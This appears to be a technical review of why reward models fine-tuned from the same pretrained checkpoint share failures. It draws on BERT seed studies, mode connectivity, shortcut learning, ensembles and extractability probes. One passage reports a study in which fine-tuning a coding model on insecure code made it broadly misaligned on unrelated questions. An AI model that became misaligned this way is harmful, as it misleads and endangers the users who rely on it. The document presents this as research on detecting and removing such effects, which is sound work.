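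The checkpoint mattered somewhat more for the chest X-rays. Across the five conditions, two fine-tuned networks disagreed on 13,093 diagnoses, compared with 16,207 for two networks trained from scratch, so pretraining reduced disagreement by 19%. However, all these test images were of the same kind as the training images, and underspecification concerns inputs about which the training data provide little information.

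### One hundred runs of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for which the model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Only the output layer's random initial weights and the order of the training examples differed between runs.

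On 9,815 held-out MNLI pairs, every run's accuracy was between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs. There were 6,526 pairs that all 100 runs labelled correctly and 526 that all of them labelled incorrectly. Those 526 pairs make up about a third of an average run's mistakes, an overlap that would be practically impossible if the runs erred independently.

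Some of the 526 pairs arguably have the wrong label. Others require counting or everyday knowledge, such as how long a forearm is. In several, the two sentences share most of their words but differ in meaning. A mistake that every run makes can come from a bad label, a missing ability or a shortcut. The same is presumably true when several reward models all disagree with a human rater.

The researchers then used HANS, a test set built to expose shortcuts in this task. For example, a model that relies on word overlap judges that the second sentence follows from the first whenever all its words appear there. Such shortcuts give the right answer for some HANS pairs and the wrong answer for others. HANS has only two labels, "follows" and "does not follow", so guessing would score 50%.

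The table shows some of the kinds of pair on which all 100 runs behaved alike, followed by three on which they differed.

| Second sentence | Correct answer | Lowest run | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active version of a passive sentence, same meaning | Follows | 99% | 100% |
| Same sentence without an adjective | Follows | 100% | 100% |
| One of two clauses joined by "and" | Follows | 100% | 100% |
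| Main clause after an "although" clause | Follows | 100% | 100% |
| Active version of a passive sentence, roles reversed | Does not follow | 0% | 4% |
| "Heard the secretary", from "heard the secretary resigned" | Does not follow | 0% | 5% |
| "The senators paid", from "the senators paid in the office danced" | Does not follow | 0% | 2% |
| One of two clauses joined by "or" | Does not follow | 0% | 3% |
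| Main clause after an "unless" clause | Does not follow | 0% | 3% |
| Subject and object swapped | Does not follow | 0% | 66% |
| Noun from a prepositional phrase made the object | Does not follow | 4% | 76% |
| The "unless" clause itself | Does not follow | 14% | 70% |

When a premise joined two clauses with "and", the runs almost always accepted that one of the clauses followed from it, which is correct. They did the same with "or", which is incorrect. They also accepted the main clause of a premise containing "although", which is correct, or "unless", which is incorrect. The near-perfect scores on some rows and near-zero scores on others therefore come from the same tendency to accept a sentence that already appears in the premise.

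On subject-object swaps, by contrast, results varied widely with the fine-tuning seed. Some runs always predicted that the swapped sentence followed from the original, for example that "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor". The best run correctly predicted that it did not follow two times out of three. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many local minima that fit the training data about equally well, and that the output layer's starting weights and the order of training examples determine which one a run reaches.

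Either the training data or the checkpoint could explain why all runs failed on the other pairs. MNLI may contain too few examples of "or" and "unless" to correct the habit, or BERT's features may make it hard to correct.

### A few basins instead of one

Such large differences between the BERT runs would be surprising if all runs from one checkpoint ended in the same basin, as the image classifiers seemed to. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, examined the same 100 BERT runs and found barriers between some of them. They first compared the five runs that did best on the word-overlap pairs with the five that did worst. The loss on ordinary MNLI examples stayed low along straight lines between the weights of two runs in the same group, but rose when the two runs came from different groups.

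They then measured every pair of runs. The height of a barrier between θ₁ and θ₂ is

BH(θ₁, θ₂) = max over α of [ L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − αL(θ₁) − (1 − α)L(θ₂) ]

which is the largest amount by which the loss L exceeds a straight line drawn between the losses at the two ends. This can miss a barrier in the middle. Suppose the loss along the line is 0.50, 0.40, 0.48, 0.40 and 0.50. It never exceeds its value at the ends, yet a bump of 0.08 separates the two low points. Juneja and colleagues therefore used the convexity gap, which is the highest barrier on any section of the line.

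Grouping runs with small gaps between them gave two clusters, of 88 and 12 runs. Average accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples was similar, at 84.4% for the larger cluster and 83.9% for the smaller. On the word-overlap pairs where the shortcut fails, it was 30.1% for the larger cluster and 9.6% for the smaller. Runs in the smaller cluster appear to treat a sentence as an unordered set of words. Runs in the larger cluster are more sensitive to syntax, but they tend to label any complete clause from the first sentence as entailed, so they often do worse when that shortcut fails.

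A barrier can also appear between two networks that behave identically, if their neurons are in a different order. The researchers looked for reorderings within each attention head that would align the runs better and found that the neurons were already aligned, so reordering is unlikely to explain the barriers.

The two basins explain only about 29% of the variance in word-overlap accuracy across the 100 runs. This estimate comes from the two clusters' averages and their standard deviations, which were 11 points for the larger cluster and 3.3 points for the smaller one. The rest of the variance is between runs in the same basin, so finding no barrier between two reward models would not show that they rank unfamiliar answers alike.

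Other tasks gave weaker versions of the same pattern. One hundred BERT runs trained to recognise duplicate questions again formed two clusters, but the clusters' average scores on a test with scrambled word order differed by only 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. Among 48 runs trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical, a barrier separated one run from the rest, and that run generalised best. With only one such run, it's hard to say whether the barrier and the better generalisation are connected.

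Runs seem to settle into a basin fairly early. When Juneja and colleagues followed the duplicate-question runs during training, those near the boundary sometimes drifted towards the better cluster, while those near the centre of either cluster became more firmly part of it. More training on the same data would probably not move a run out of the worse basin.

Results from RoBERTa suggest that the split depends on how the model was trained. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer. Its runs showed no clear clusters and did better on the word-overlap test. Longer pretraining may therefore make runs less likely to reach some bad solutions, although RoBERTa's pretraining also differed in other ways.

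The clusters also largely disappeared when the researchers first trained BERT's output layer with the rest of the network frozen, then trained the whole network. The loss for the output layer alone is convex, so the runs reach similar output layers and begin full fine-tuning from nearly the same place. Reward models trained this way might vary less between seeds, but they could still share any mistakes that the frozen features make more likely.

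### Shortcuts that survive fine-tuning

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) tested whether a network keeps a known shortcut when fine-tuning leaves it in the same basin. They added a small box to some of the training images in CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. The box's position revealed the image's class. They trained a network on the modified dataset, then fine-tuned it on images without boxes.

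With a small or medium learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, the fine-tuned network usually had no barrier between it and the original, and it still followed the box. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the network learned to ignore the box. The exception was a network whose original training images all had informative boxes. It had learned nothing about the objects themselves, so it had to change even with a small learning rate.

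In a harder version of the test, fine-tuning used only 2,500 images without boxes. The table shows the results when 60% of the original training images had informative boxes. In the last column, the box indicates one class and the image is random, so a network that ignores the box should score about 10%.

| Fine-tuning method | Accuracy without a box | Accuracy with a randomly placed box | Agreement with the box on a random image |
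|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, learning rate 0.001 | 75.8% | 17.5% | 90.1% |
| Whole network, learning rate 0.01 | 75.7% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| New output layer only | 71.6% | 36.3% | 57.1% |
| New output layer, then whole network | 70.6% | 21.0% | 70.7% |
| Method that pushes the weights across a barrier | 74.1% | 73.4% | 8.8% |

Accuracy on images without a box does not reveal the problem. The first two networks score about 76% on those images, but a misplaced box reduces their accuracy to less than a quarter. With a larger learning rate, networks learned to ignore the box in this version too, but their accuracy on ordinary images was often poor because 2,500 images are too few to replace much of what the network had learned.

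The rows with a new output layer most closely resemble reward modelling. The new layer was trained on images without boxes, yet its predictions followed the box on most random images. In the fixed-feature model, a feature that never varies in the training data keeps its random starting weight, so different runs should respond to it differently. This assumes the feature is separate from the others. Here the network had presumably learned to represent "box in the dog position" and "looks like a dog" with some of the same features, so an output layer that learns to use one also uses the other.

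Something similar could happen in a reward model. If a checkpoint represents confident wording and correct content with overlapping features, every run that learns to reward correct content would also reward confident wording. The runs would share this mistake even if the two answers in each training pair were equally confident.

The method in the last row removes the shortcut by raising the loss at points between the new weights and the old ones, while making the average features of each class similar with and without boxes. It needs images that contain the shortcut, so developers would have to know beforehand what the shortcut is.

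Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if there is a barrier between two networks, even after accounting for differences in neuron order, the networks must rely on different properties of the input. They prove this for a simplified network with one hidden layer. Networks without a barrier between them can also rely on different properties, as the variation within BERT's larger basin suggests. Lubana and colleagues compare a network before and after fine-tuning and average the results over three seeds, so their experiments show that a shortcut can persist but not how much its strength varies from run to run.

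### Ensembles of reward models

Gleave and Irving tried to make reward models from one checkpoint differ as much as fine-tuning allowed. Each model had a randomly initialized last layer and was trained on its own random half of the comparisons, so any two models shared only about a quarter of the full dataset.

They first tested whether disagreement among the members could help decide which comparisons to have people label. They trained a reward model with 417 million parameters, using up to 4,096 labels from a pool of about 93,000 comparisons of summaries. At each step, they drew 16 comparisons at random and chose the one on which the members' predictions varied most. Over five seeds, neither this method nor two other selection rules did significantly better than choosing comparisons at random.

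In earlier work, a similar method had reduced the amount of data needed in about three quarters of the simulated robotics tasks and Atari games. Gleave and Irving suspect that the shared checkpoint is responsible here too. They say that staying close to the checkpoint lets a reward model learn from little data but also keeps the members of an ensemble alike.

Their experiments are consistent with this explanation but do not test it, because none used an ensemble built from several checkpoints. The comparisons may all have been about equally informative, in which case no selection rule could have helped much. But disagreement correlated only weakly with error in their test with known label probabilities, which suggests that poor uncertainty estimates were at least part of the problem. Resampling the data increased that correlation slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant.

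They also extrapolate from ensembles of up to 42 members to suggest that thousands of members might be enough. This seems optimistic. If the members' predictions are normally distributed, an estimate of their variance has a standard error of √(2/(J − 1)) times the true variance, where J is the number of members. The standard error is therefore 100% of the true variance with three members, 22% with 42 and about 4% with 1,000. An ensemble of 42 already removes most of the noise in the estimate, and adding members can't reveal an error that all of them make.

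An ensemble needs less memory when its members share more of their weights. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, gave each member its own small additions to one frozen network. For a weight matrix W, member n uses W + BₙAₙ, where Aₙ and Bₙ are narrow matrices with far fewer entries than W. Aₙ starts with random values and Bₙ with zeros, so every member starts with the same pretrained layers. They found that this ensemble estimated uncertainty poorly and suspected its members were too similar.

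Their remedy was to stack the matrices A₁, A₂ and so on, and to encourage a large value of

‖A‖_* / ‖A‖_F

during training. The numerator is the sum of the stacked matrix's singular values and the denominator is the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose two members each have a single row of length 1. If the rows are identical, the ratio is 1. If they are at right angles, it is √2, or about 1.41. The ratio is larger when the members read different directions in the network's internal state.

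Zhai and colleagues report that the more diverse ensembles estimated uncertainty effectively on two preference datasets. But narrow random matrices in a large network start out nearly at right angles to each other, so the extra term can mainly keep them from becoming alike during training. Ensemble members that use different directions can still produce the same wrong ranking, because they share the frozen weights and the preference data.

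An ensemble can also be several output layers on one completely frozen network. The fixed-feature model then applies exactly, so after long training on the same data, the members disagree only because of their random starting weights.

### Why disagreement need not indicate error

The members of such an ensemble can give widely different scores even when they agree on every ranking. Suppose three reward models score two answers to the same prompt, A and B, as follows:

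| Reward model | Score of A | Score of B | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | −3 | −4 | 1 |

The scores of A have a standard deviation of 4, but all three models prefer A by exactly one point. The scores vary only because the Bradley-Terry loss does not determine the constant added to every score for a given prompt. If people prefer B, all three models are wrong, and the standard deviation of their margins is still zero.

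Such constants can also hide real disagreement. Suppose they have a standard deviation of 4 across models and, independently, the models disagree about one answer with a standard deviation of 1. The total standard deviation for that answer is √17, or about 4.12, so a penalty based on the standard deviation of raw scores would rise by only 0.12. Comparing margins or preference probabilities avoids this problem. Gleave and Irving measured the variance of preference probabilities, so arbitrary constants cannot explain why their correlation was weak.

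Seeds can disagree without either making a serious mistake, even when disagreement is measured in margins. When two answers are almost equally good, small differences between seeds can reverse their order, but choosing the worse one does little harm.

The BERT runs disagreed on some kinds of sentence pairs and agreed on wrong answers for others. When a noun from a prepositional phrase became the object of the second sentence, average accuracy was 41% and the standard deviation across runs was 18 points, so comparing a few runs would have revealed a problem. When a passive sentence became an active one with the roles reversed, average accuracy was 1% and the standard deviation was 1 point. No run scored above 4% on those pairs, so any two runs gave the same wrong answer to at least 92% of them. Trusting answers on which the runs agreed would have meant accepting nearly all of these mistakes.

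## Experiments on which features pretraining makes easy to use

All 100 of McCoy and colleagues' BERT runs mishandled "or" and "unless", but the experiment could not separate the effect of the training data from that of the checkpoint. In other experiments, researchers choose which property of the input determines the label, add a shortcut that usually accompanies it, and control how often training examples have one without the other. Most of this work dates from 2020 to 2024 and uses models such as BERT and GPT-2, which are very small by current standards.

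### Measuring extractability

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, begin with the finding that BERT's representations encode who did what to whom. A probing classifier, which predicts a property of a text from a network's internal representations, can recover this information with more than 90% accuracy. Yet after fine-tuning on MNLI, BERT still often judges that a sentence entails the same sentence with its subject and object swapped. The data did not force this mistake, since about 10% of the MNLI examples with overlapping words contradict the shortcut of treating word overlap as a sign of entailment.

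Their hypothesis was that two things determine whether a fine-tuned model uses the intended feature: how extractable it is compared with the shortcut, and how many training examples separate the two. To measure extractability, they used minimum description length (MDL). This is the number of bits it takes to send someone a feature's labels for a set of texts when both sides already have the representations of those texts. The sender divides the examples into blocks of growing size and sends the first block's labels at one bit each. For every later block, a classifier trained on the earlier blocks predicts the labels, and good predictions make them cheaper to send:

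MDL = n₁ − Σᵢ log₂ p(labels of block i + 1 | classifier trained on blocks 1 to i)

where n₁ is the number of labels in the first block.

Suppose a classifier predicts 1,000 labels. It guesses until it has learned the feature, then gives each correct label a probability of 99%. Each label takes one bit to encode when the classifier guesses and about 0.014 bits after it has learned the feature. If it learns the feature after 100 examples, the MDL is about 113 bits. If it needs 800 examples, the MDL is about 803 bits. The final accuracy is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show that one feature was much easier to learn. In the experiments by Lovering and colleagues, probing accuracy did not predict which feature a model would use.

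Their measure of relative extractability is MDL(shortcut) / MDL(intended feature). Above 1, the intended feature is the easier one to extract.

They train the whole network for these classifiers, so their MDL measures how quickly a feature can be learned by fine-tuning, not just how easily it can be read from the frozen checkpoint. This makes the measure more relevant to reward models, whose developers usually train the whole network too. It also makes the predictor similar to the outcome, because both come from fine-tuning the same network on similar sentences. Still, it was not obvious that learning speeds measured separately would predict which feature the network relies on when both are available.

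Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021) reached a similar view of probing from theory in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*. They argue that a probe should measure how strongly a representation favours good solutions to a particular task, and they give a Bayesian way to estimate this. On some tasks, fastText, an older system of word vectors, scored higher than BERT. By this measure, a larger and more capable checkpoint doesn't necessarily make every useful feature easier to learn.

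### How much counterevidence a shortcut needs

Lovering and colleagues used training sets in which the intended feature always determines the label. Most examples contain both that feature and the shortcut, or neither, so either feature predicts their labels. The rest are counterexamples, which contain the shortcut without the intended feature. They varied the share of counterexamples from 0% to 50% and measured how often the trained model mislabeled new counterexamples.

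They first trained a small network from scratch on sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was always the presence of the number 2. In one task, the intended feature was the presence of the number 1, which was slightly easier to extract than the shortcut (relative extractability 1.26). The network made no errors once 200 of the 200,000 training examples (0.1%) contradicted the shortcut. In another task, the intended feature was whether the first and last numbers matched, which was much harder to extract than the shortcut (relative extractability 0.001). The network still relied on the shortcut when a large share of the training data contradicted it.

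The MDL for matching numbers was 397,640 bits, more than sending the labels without a classifier would have taken. Lovering and colleagues attribute this to the classifiers overfitting the small early blocks and making confident mistakes. An MDL this high shows that the feature was very hard to learn, but the exact value means little.

They then fine-tuned four pretrained language models (BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5) to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. They built 20 datasets from templates, each with a different pair of features, and started from 2,000 examples per dataset. One intended feature was the rule that "ever" needs a suitable context, such as a negation with the right scope. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" and "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" both contain a negation, but only the first is grammatical. The second is therefore a counterexample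 to the shortcut of looking for a negation.

The table shows the rank correlation between MDL and performance across feature pairs. Performance is the F-score (from 0 to 1) averaged over all test sets and all shares of counterexamples.

| Model | MDL of intended feature | MDL of shortcut | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.72 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| RoBERTa | −0.26 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| GPT-2 | −0.56 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
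| T5 | −0.91 | 0.04 | 0.57 |

Models generally did better when the intended feature was easy to extract compared with the shortcut. The ratio of the two features' extractability accounts for between about a third and 70% of the variance in the ranks. For T5, however, the MDL of the intended feature alone predicted performance better than the ratio did. The result for GPT-2 depends on how performance is measured. When Lovering and colleagues used the smallest share of counterexamples that produced a nearly perfect score, the correlation with the ratio was −0.79 for BERT but only −0.29 for GPT-2, and the GPT-2 correlation was not statistically significant.

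The learning curves show that when the shortcut was much easier to extract than the intended feature, models needed a large share of counterexamples to stop using it. When the intended feature was easier to extract, models used it even without counterexamples, although the data did not distinguish it from the shortcut. An inherited preference can therefore help as well as harm.

Natural datasets may offer less of this help. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) found that models such as BERT resist shortcuts mainly by generalising from a few counterexamples. When counterexamples were very scarce, pretrained models did as badly as models trained from scratch. The tasks included judging whether one sentence follows from another, where the intended feature is presumably much harder to extract than word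 overlap.

Lovering and colleagues say they have not shown that extractability is the cause. The feature pairs differed in many ways besides their MDL. To test causation, researchers could change the extractability of one feature before fine-tuning, for example by first training the checkpoint on a related task, and then check whether the fine-tuned model's use of that feature changes.

Comparisons with models trained from scratch provide some evidence that pretraining itself affects which rule a model learns. In a seminar talk, Warstadt (2023) summarised earlier findings that, on ambiguous data about English grammar, language models trained from scratch usually learned a surface rule, while pretrained ones usually learned the linguistic rule. However, he noted that the pretraining text contains some direct evidence for the linguistic rule. A pretrained model may therefore already have seen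 examples that the fine-tuning data leave out.

### The same features in different checkpoints

The explanation for shared failures requires both that models prefer extractable features and that extractability depends on the checkpoint. If extractability did not vary, changing the checkpoint would make no difference. Lovering and colleagues measured MDL for the same features in several models, so their figures can be compared across checkpoints. The table gives the ratios for three pairs.

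| Intended feature and shortcut | BERT | RoBERTa | GPT-2 | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct use of "ever"; sentence length | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 1.09 |
| Verb agrees with its subject; verb agrees with the nearest noun | 2.70 | 1.33 | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| Correct use of an empty object position; sentence length | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

In the first row, length is about four times easier to learn than the grammatical rule for BERT, but slightly harder for T5. In the second, the intended feature is easier for BERT and the shortcut is easier for GPT-2. In the third, length is much easier for all four. If these ratios determined the outcome, models fine-tuned from different checkpoints would make different mistakes on the first two tasks but the same mistake on the third.

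The ratios may not be reliable for comparing models, however. T5 generally needed more counterexamples than BERT, even though its ratios are higher in two of these three rows. The researchers suspect this is because they gave T5 a linear output layer instead of having it generate text, as it did in pretraining. The correlations show that the ratio can rank feature pairs within one checkpoint, but not that it can predict whether one checkpoint will use a shortcut that another won't.

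### The same pattern under reinforcement learning

In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) tested whether the pattern holds when a model learns from rewards. They trained GPT-2 to continue the opening of a film review. The model received a high reward for positive text if the prompt contained the intended feature, and for negative text if it didn't. An already trained sentiment classifier scored the text.

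They planted feature pairs by changing the prompts and measured the MDL of each feature with five probe seeds. The last column shows the share of counterexamples that GPT-2 needed to earn a high reward on new counterexamples.

| Intended feature | Shortcut | Relative extractability | Counterexamples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces near the start | Hyphen at the start | 0.19 | 50% |
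| High rating out of ten | The word "review" | 0.57 | 5% |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | The word "a" | 0.65 | 1% |
| Dollar sign after a hash sign | Hash sign | 1.33 | None |
| Dollar sign before a hash sign | Hash sign | 1.58 | None |
| Hyphen at the start | Even number of spaces near the start | 5.64 | None |

The hypothesis predicts this order. Cruz and colleagues also report a positive correlation between relative extractability and reward when there were no counterexamples. They describe their correlations as statistically significant but do not give coefficients. They found similar results for a larger GPT-2 and for a task involving toxic text, although they used the smaller model's MDL values for the larger model.

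GPT-2 sometimes did well on counterexamples without having learned the intended rule. Cruz and colleagues also tested prompts with the intended feature but no shortcut, a combination that never occurred in training. Results were mixed, and more counterexamples did not help for most of the harder features. GPT-2 may have learned a separate response to each of the three kinds of prompt in the training data. With many counterexamples and a very hard feature, it sometimes wrote negative text regardless of the prompt.

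The researchers excluded runs that failed to earn a high reward when neither feature was present. They consider this normal practice because developers rarely keep a model that training has made worse. But the results cover only the runs that succeeded, and are weaker evidence of how often different seeds reach the same solution.

Here, the text generator might learn a shortcut, while the reward model stays fixed. Fine-tuning a reward model is closer to the supervised training in Lovering and colleagues' experiments. But if developers start both models from the same checkpoint, the text generator might favour some of the features that the reward model overvalues.

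### Predictive features and available features

A model might use a shortcut because the shortcut predicts the label well or because it is easy to use. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) varied these two properties separately. They call the first predictivity, measured as the share of training labels that can be predicted correctly from the feature alone. They call the second availability.

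The synthetic data came from two hidden numbers, one for the intended feature and one for the shortcut. Each number set the strength of a random pattern in a 100-dimensional input. Multiplying a pattern by a larger factor made its feature more available without changing how well that feature predicted the label. The intended feature was always 90% predictive, and the shortcut was never more predictive.

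Because the features were correlated, even an ideal classifier would use the shortcut to some extent. Hermann and colleagues therefore calculated how much the statistically best classifier would rely on the shortcut and measured how much more a trained network relied on it, on a scale from −1 to 1. When the features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. If the shortcut was available enough, they could rely more on it even when it was less predictive. A shortcut with 85% predictivity and 64 times the scale of the intended feature produced this bias, which was stronger in deeper networks.

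Linear models had little bias, whereas in the worked example of the reward head, doubling the scale of length changed the ranking. The results differ because length and quality always varied together in the worked example, so many heads fitted equally well and scale determined which one gradient descent found. In Hermann and colleagues' data, the features were only partly correlated, so a linear classifier has one best solution. Making a feature ten times larger just makes its best weight ten times smaller, provided that training runs long enough to find it.

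Adding a hidden layer with a nonlinear activation function brought the bias back. Hermann and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for very wide two-layer networks, based on the neural tangent kernel. They find an availability bias in networks with ReLU, a common activation function that turns negative values into zero, but not in linear networks. The argument relies on approximations, including the assumption that features vary little within each class.

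The same thing happened with images. The researchers trained ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the class. The network relied too much on the larger shape. When the circle was four times as available as the square, the network relied too much on the circle even where it was less predictive.

This makes the result from the fixed-feature model less reassuring for reward models. In that model, adding pairs where the shorter answer was better made every run rank answers correctly, but a nonlinear network trained on similar pairs may still give length more weight than the data justify. Hermann and colleagues set availability through the inputs rather than through pretraining, so their experiments are evidence that networks generally tend to overuse available features, but don't show how much pretraining changes the availability of length or quality.

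### A thin layer over existing abilities

If fine-tuning mostly builds on features that already exist, it should leave the pretrained computation largely intact. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, tested this with abilities they had put into the models themselves. They used Tracr, a tool that turns a short program into the weights of a Transformer, to build a model that counts how often one letter occurs. In a second set-up, a small Transformer learned to count through ordinary pretraining on strings from an artificial grammar.

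They then fine-tuned the models to count a different letter. In some training sets, they planted a shortcut by keeping the difference between the two counts constant. Suppose the model can already count a's and is learning to count b's, and every training string has two more b's than a's. The model can answer correctly by counting the a's and adding two, but on a new string with three of each, this method gives five instead of three.

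Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning rarely changed the underlying ability much. It usually added what they call a wrapper, a small transformation of the old result, such as adding two to it. They could often locate the wrapper in a few neurons or weights, and when they removed these, the model went back to its original task. A linear probe could still recover the original answer from the fine-tuned model. When an ability seemed to have disappeared, a few steps of training on the original data brought it back. Jain and colleagues report similar results for language models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories.

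This suggests how different fine-tuning seeds could produce the same mistake. The wrappers might differ in detail, but if they all transform the same inherited count, they will all fail when that count is misleading. A reward model might similarly add a small scoring rule to an existing representation of length or tone. The analogy is limited because a large language model has many more abilities than a model built to count one letter, so two runs could build on different ones. The fine-tuning runs also used much lower learning rates than pretraining, as is usual, which favours small changes.

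A feature can also remain easy to extract when the model uses it less. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) applied MDL probes to word overlap and negation, two shortcuts in sentence-pair tasks, and reported that methods meant to reduce bias made these features more accessible in the representations. So even if length is easy to extract from a finished reward model, the model may not reward length. Lovering and colleagues' predictions concern extractability before fine-tuning, and they checked those predictions against behaviour.

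### Shortcuts that the fine-tuning data never mention

A stronger claim is that a shortcut in the checkpoint can survive fine-tuning on data that don't contain it. In *LEVI*, Roh, Liu and colleagues (2024) attribute this result to Xue and colleagues (2023) and restate it for a model with two input features, the shortcut and the intended feature. The shortcut is zero in every fine-tuning example. If its pretrained weight, w₁, is nonzero, the weight stays nonzero after fine-tuning.

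For a linear model, the proof is that an input that is always zero adds nothing to the gradient for its weight, so gradient descent never changes w₁. The same argument explained why a reward head keeps its random starting weight on a feature that never varies within a pair. In the version by Roh and colleagues, the starting weight comes from pretraining, so all runs from one checkpoint would inherit the same shortcut.

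This assumes that the shortcut is a separate input, that the fine-tuning data contains none of it, and that training does not include weight decay. The last assumption may matter little in a short run. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a typical weight decay of 0.1, for example, 10,000 steps shrink an otherwise unchanged weight by only about 1%.

Reward models also start with a new random head. Even if the shortcut survives inside the network, one run's head may reward it and another's may penalise it, as happened with the third feature in the worked example. Taken literally, the lemma then implies that runs will disagree rather than fail in the same way. Runs would share the failure only if the shortcut overlapped with features that the training data reward, as the boxes apparently did in Lubana and colleagues' image networks.

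Roh and colleagues add that fine-tuning data can introduce a second shortcut. In their example, a duck classifier inherits a reliance on backgrounds from pretraining, then learns from its fine-tuning images that ducks are white. To test whether such problems combine, they fine-tuned the language model T5x to recommend films and products and evaluated it on 20 changes in the data, such as later dates or different groups of users. The fine-tuned model did worse on these than both the pretrained model and a model trained from scratch on the fine-tuning data.

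That result fits the explanation, but the researchers did not plant a shortcut in T5x or identify one that survived. Fine-tuning might also have damaged useful pretrained features, which would lower performance on new data without any inherited shortcut. The researchers' remedy combines the pretrained model's intermediate layers with a small model trained from scratch, which has no shortcuts from pretraining. It improved performance on both familiar and new data. Xue and colleagues instead fine-tuned on a balanced dataset, which requires knowing the shortcut in advance.

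### From planted features to reward models

Lovering and colleagues' set-up applies fairly directly to preference data. A counterexample is a pair in which the shortcut favours the rejected answer, such as a short, good answer preferred to a long, poor one. Their results suggest that the share of such pairs a reward model needs to avoid relying on the shortcut will depend on how easily its checkpoint can represent length and quality.

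But noisy labels would make counterexamples less informative. In their experiments, the intended feature always gave the right label, but human raters make mistakes. Suppose 5% of pairs are counterexamples, in which the shorter answer is better. With perfect labels, always choosing the longer answer is right 95% of the time, and always choosing the better answer is right every time. If raters make mistakes in 20% of comparisons, the longer answer matches the label 77% of the time and the better answer 80%, so the advantage of learning quality falls from 5 points to 3. Quality is also less clearly defined than a rule of grammar, and a reward model may have to combine many features to judge it.

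Researchers have also planted unwanted properties in fine-tuning data for newer language models. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes models that reproduce an incidental property of their training data on inputs unlike any in those data. In one of its examples, from 2025, researchers fine-tuned a coding model on insecure code, and it became broadly misaligned on unrelated questions about ethics and history. The fine-tuning task included no such questions, so the way the checkpoint represented insecure code presumably influenced how far the effect spread. The paper proposes GRASP, a method that removes directions associated with the unwanted property from the training gradient without anyone having to label the property first.

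Mixing in other data may also help. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters after fine-tuning on 40,000 texts about a narrow subject. The subject could be identified from changes in the models' internal activations. Adding one pretraining text for every ten fine-tuning texts made the subject much harder to detect, although in Qwen3 1.7B the traces never disappeared completely. Pretraining texts have no preference labels, so mixing them into reward model training would require a second loss, such as predicting the next word.

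A developer could measure relative extractability before training a reward model. Length is easy to label automatically, and MDL probes on several candidate checkpoints would show which checkpoint makes length easiest to learn. Probing for quality is harder because it needs labels that don't share the biases of the preference data. Pairs of equally long answers, one with a known factual error, would be a reasonable start, though they cover only one part of quality.

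## Reward models trained from different pretraining seeds

BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5 differ in architecture, training text and objective, so comparing them cannot show which of these differences makes a feature easy to use. Pretraining the same model several times with different seeds gives a cleaner comparison, because only the initial weights and the selection or order of the training texts change.

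### Twenty-five copies of BERT

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, pretrained BERT 25 times on Wikipedia and a collection of books. They used the 25 checkpoints to study gender stereotypes, as D'Amour and colleagues had done with five checkpoints. They froze each checkpoint and trained five small classifiers on its output, each with a different fine-tuning seed, to identify which noun a pronoun refers to. A classifier's bias score was the correlation between its gender preferences for 60 occupations and US employment statistics.

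The bias scores, averaged over the five classifiers for each checkpoint, had a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.11 across checkpoints. Averages of random groups of five, drawn from all the classifiers regardless of checkpoint, had a standard deviation of only 0.05, which estimates the spread expected if the pretraining seed made no difference.

The checkpoint's effect can be roughly estimated from those two figures. The average of a random group of five has a fifth of the variance of a single classifier, so single classifiers have a variance of about 5 × 0.05² = 0.0125. The checkpoint averages have a variance of 0.11² = 0.0121, nearly as large. Most of the variation therefore comes from the pretraining seed, although the figures are rounded and the classifiers' own seeds could contribute up to a third. Accuracy varied little across checkpoints, at 62.6% with a standard deviation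 of 1.2 points, so it did not reveal the differences in bias.

Five classifiers per checkpoint is a small sample. When the researchers trained 25 more for each of five checkpoints, four of the checkpoints looked more alike than before. The fifth still stood out, with a bias score of 0.57, compared with 0.37 for the checkpoint they tested it against (p = 0.009).

All the checkpoints were biased towards the stereotypes, with scores between about 0.1 and 0.7, so the pretraining seed changed the strength of the bias but not its direction. The direction probably came from the pretraining text. Sellam and colleagues continued pretraining each checkpoint for 50,000 steps on text in which they randomly swapped male and female pronouns, and estimated that this reduced the average bias score from 0.42 to 0.26.

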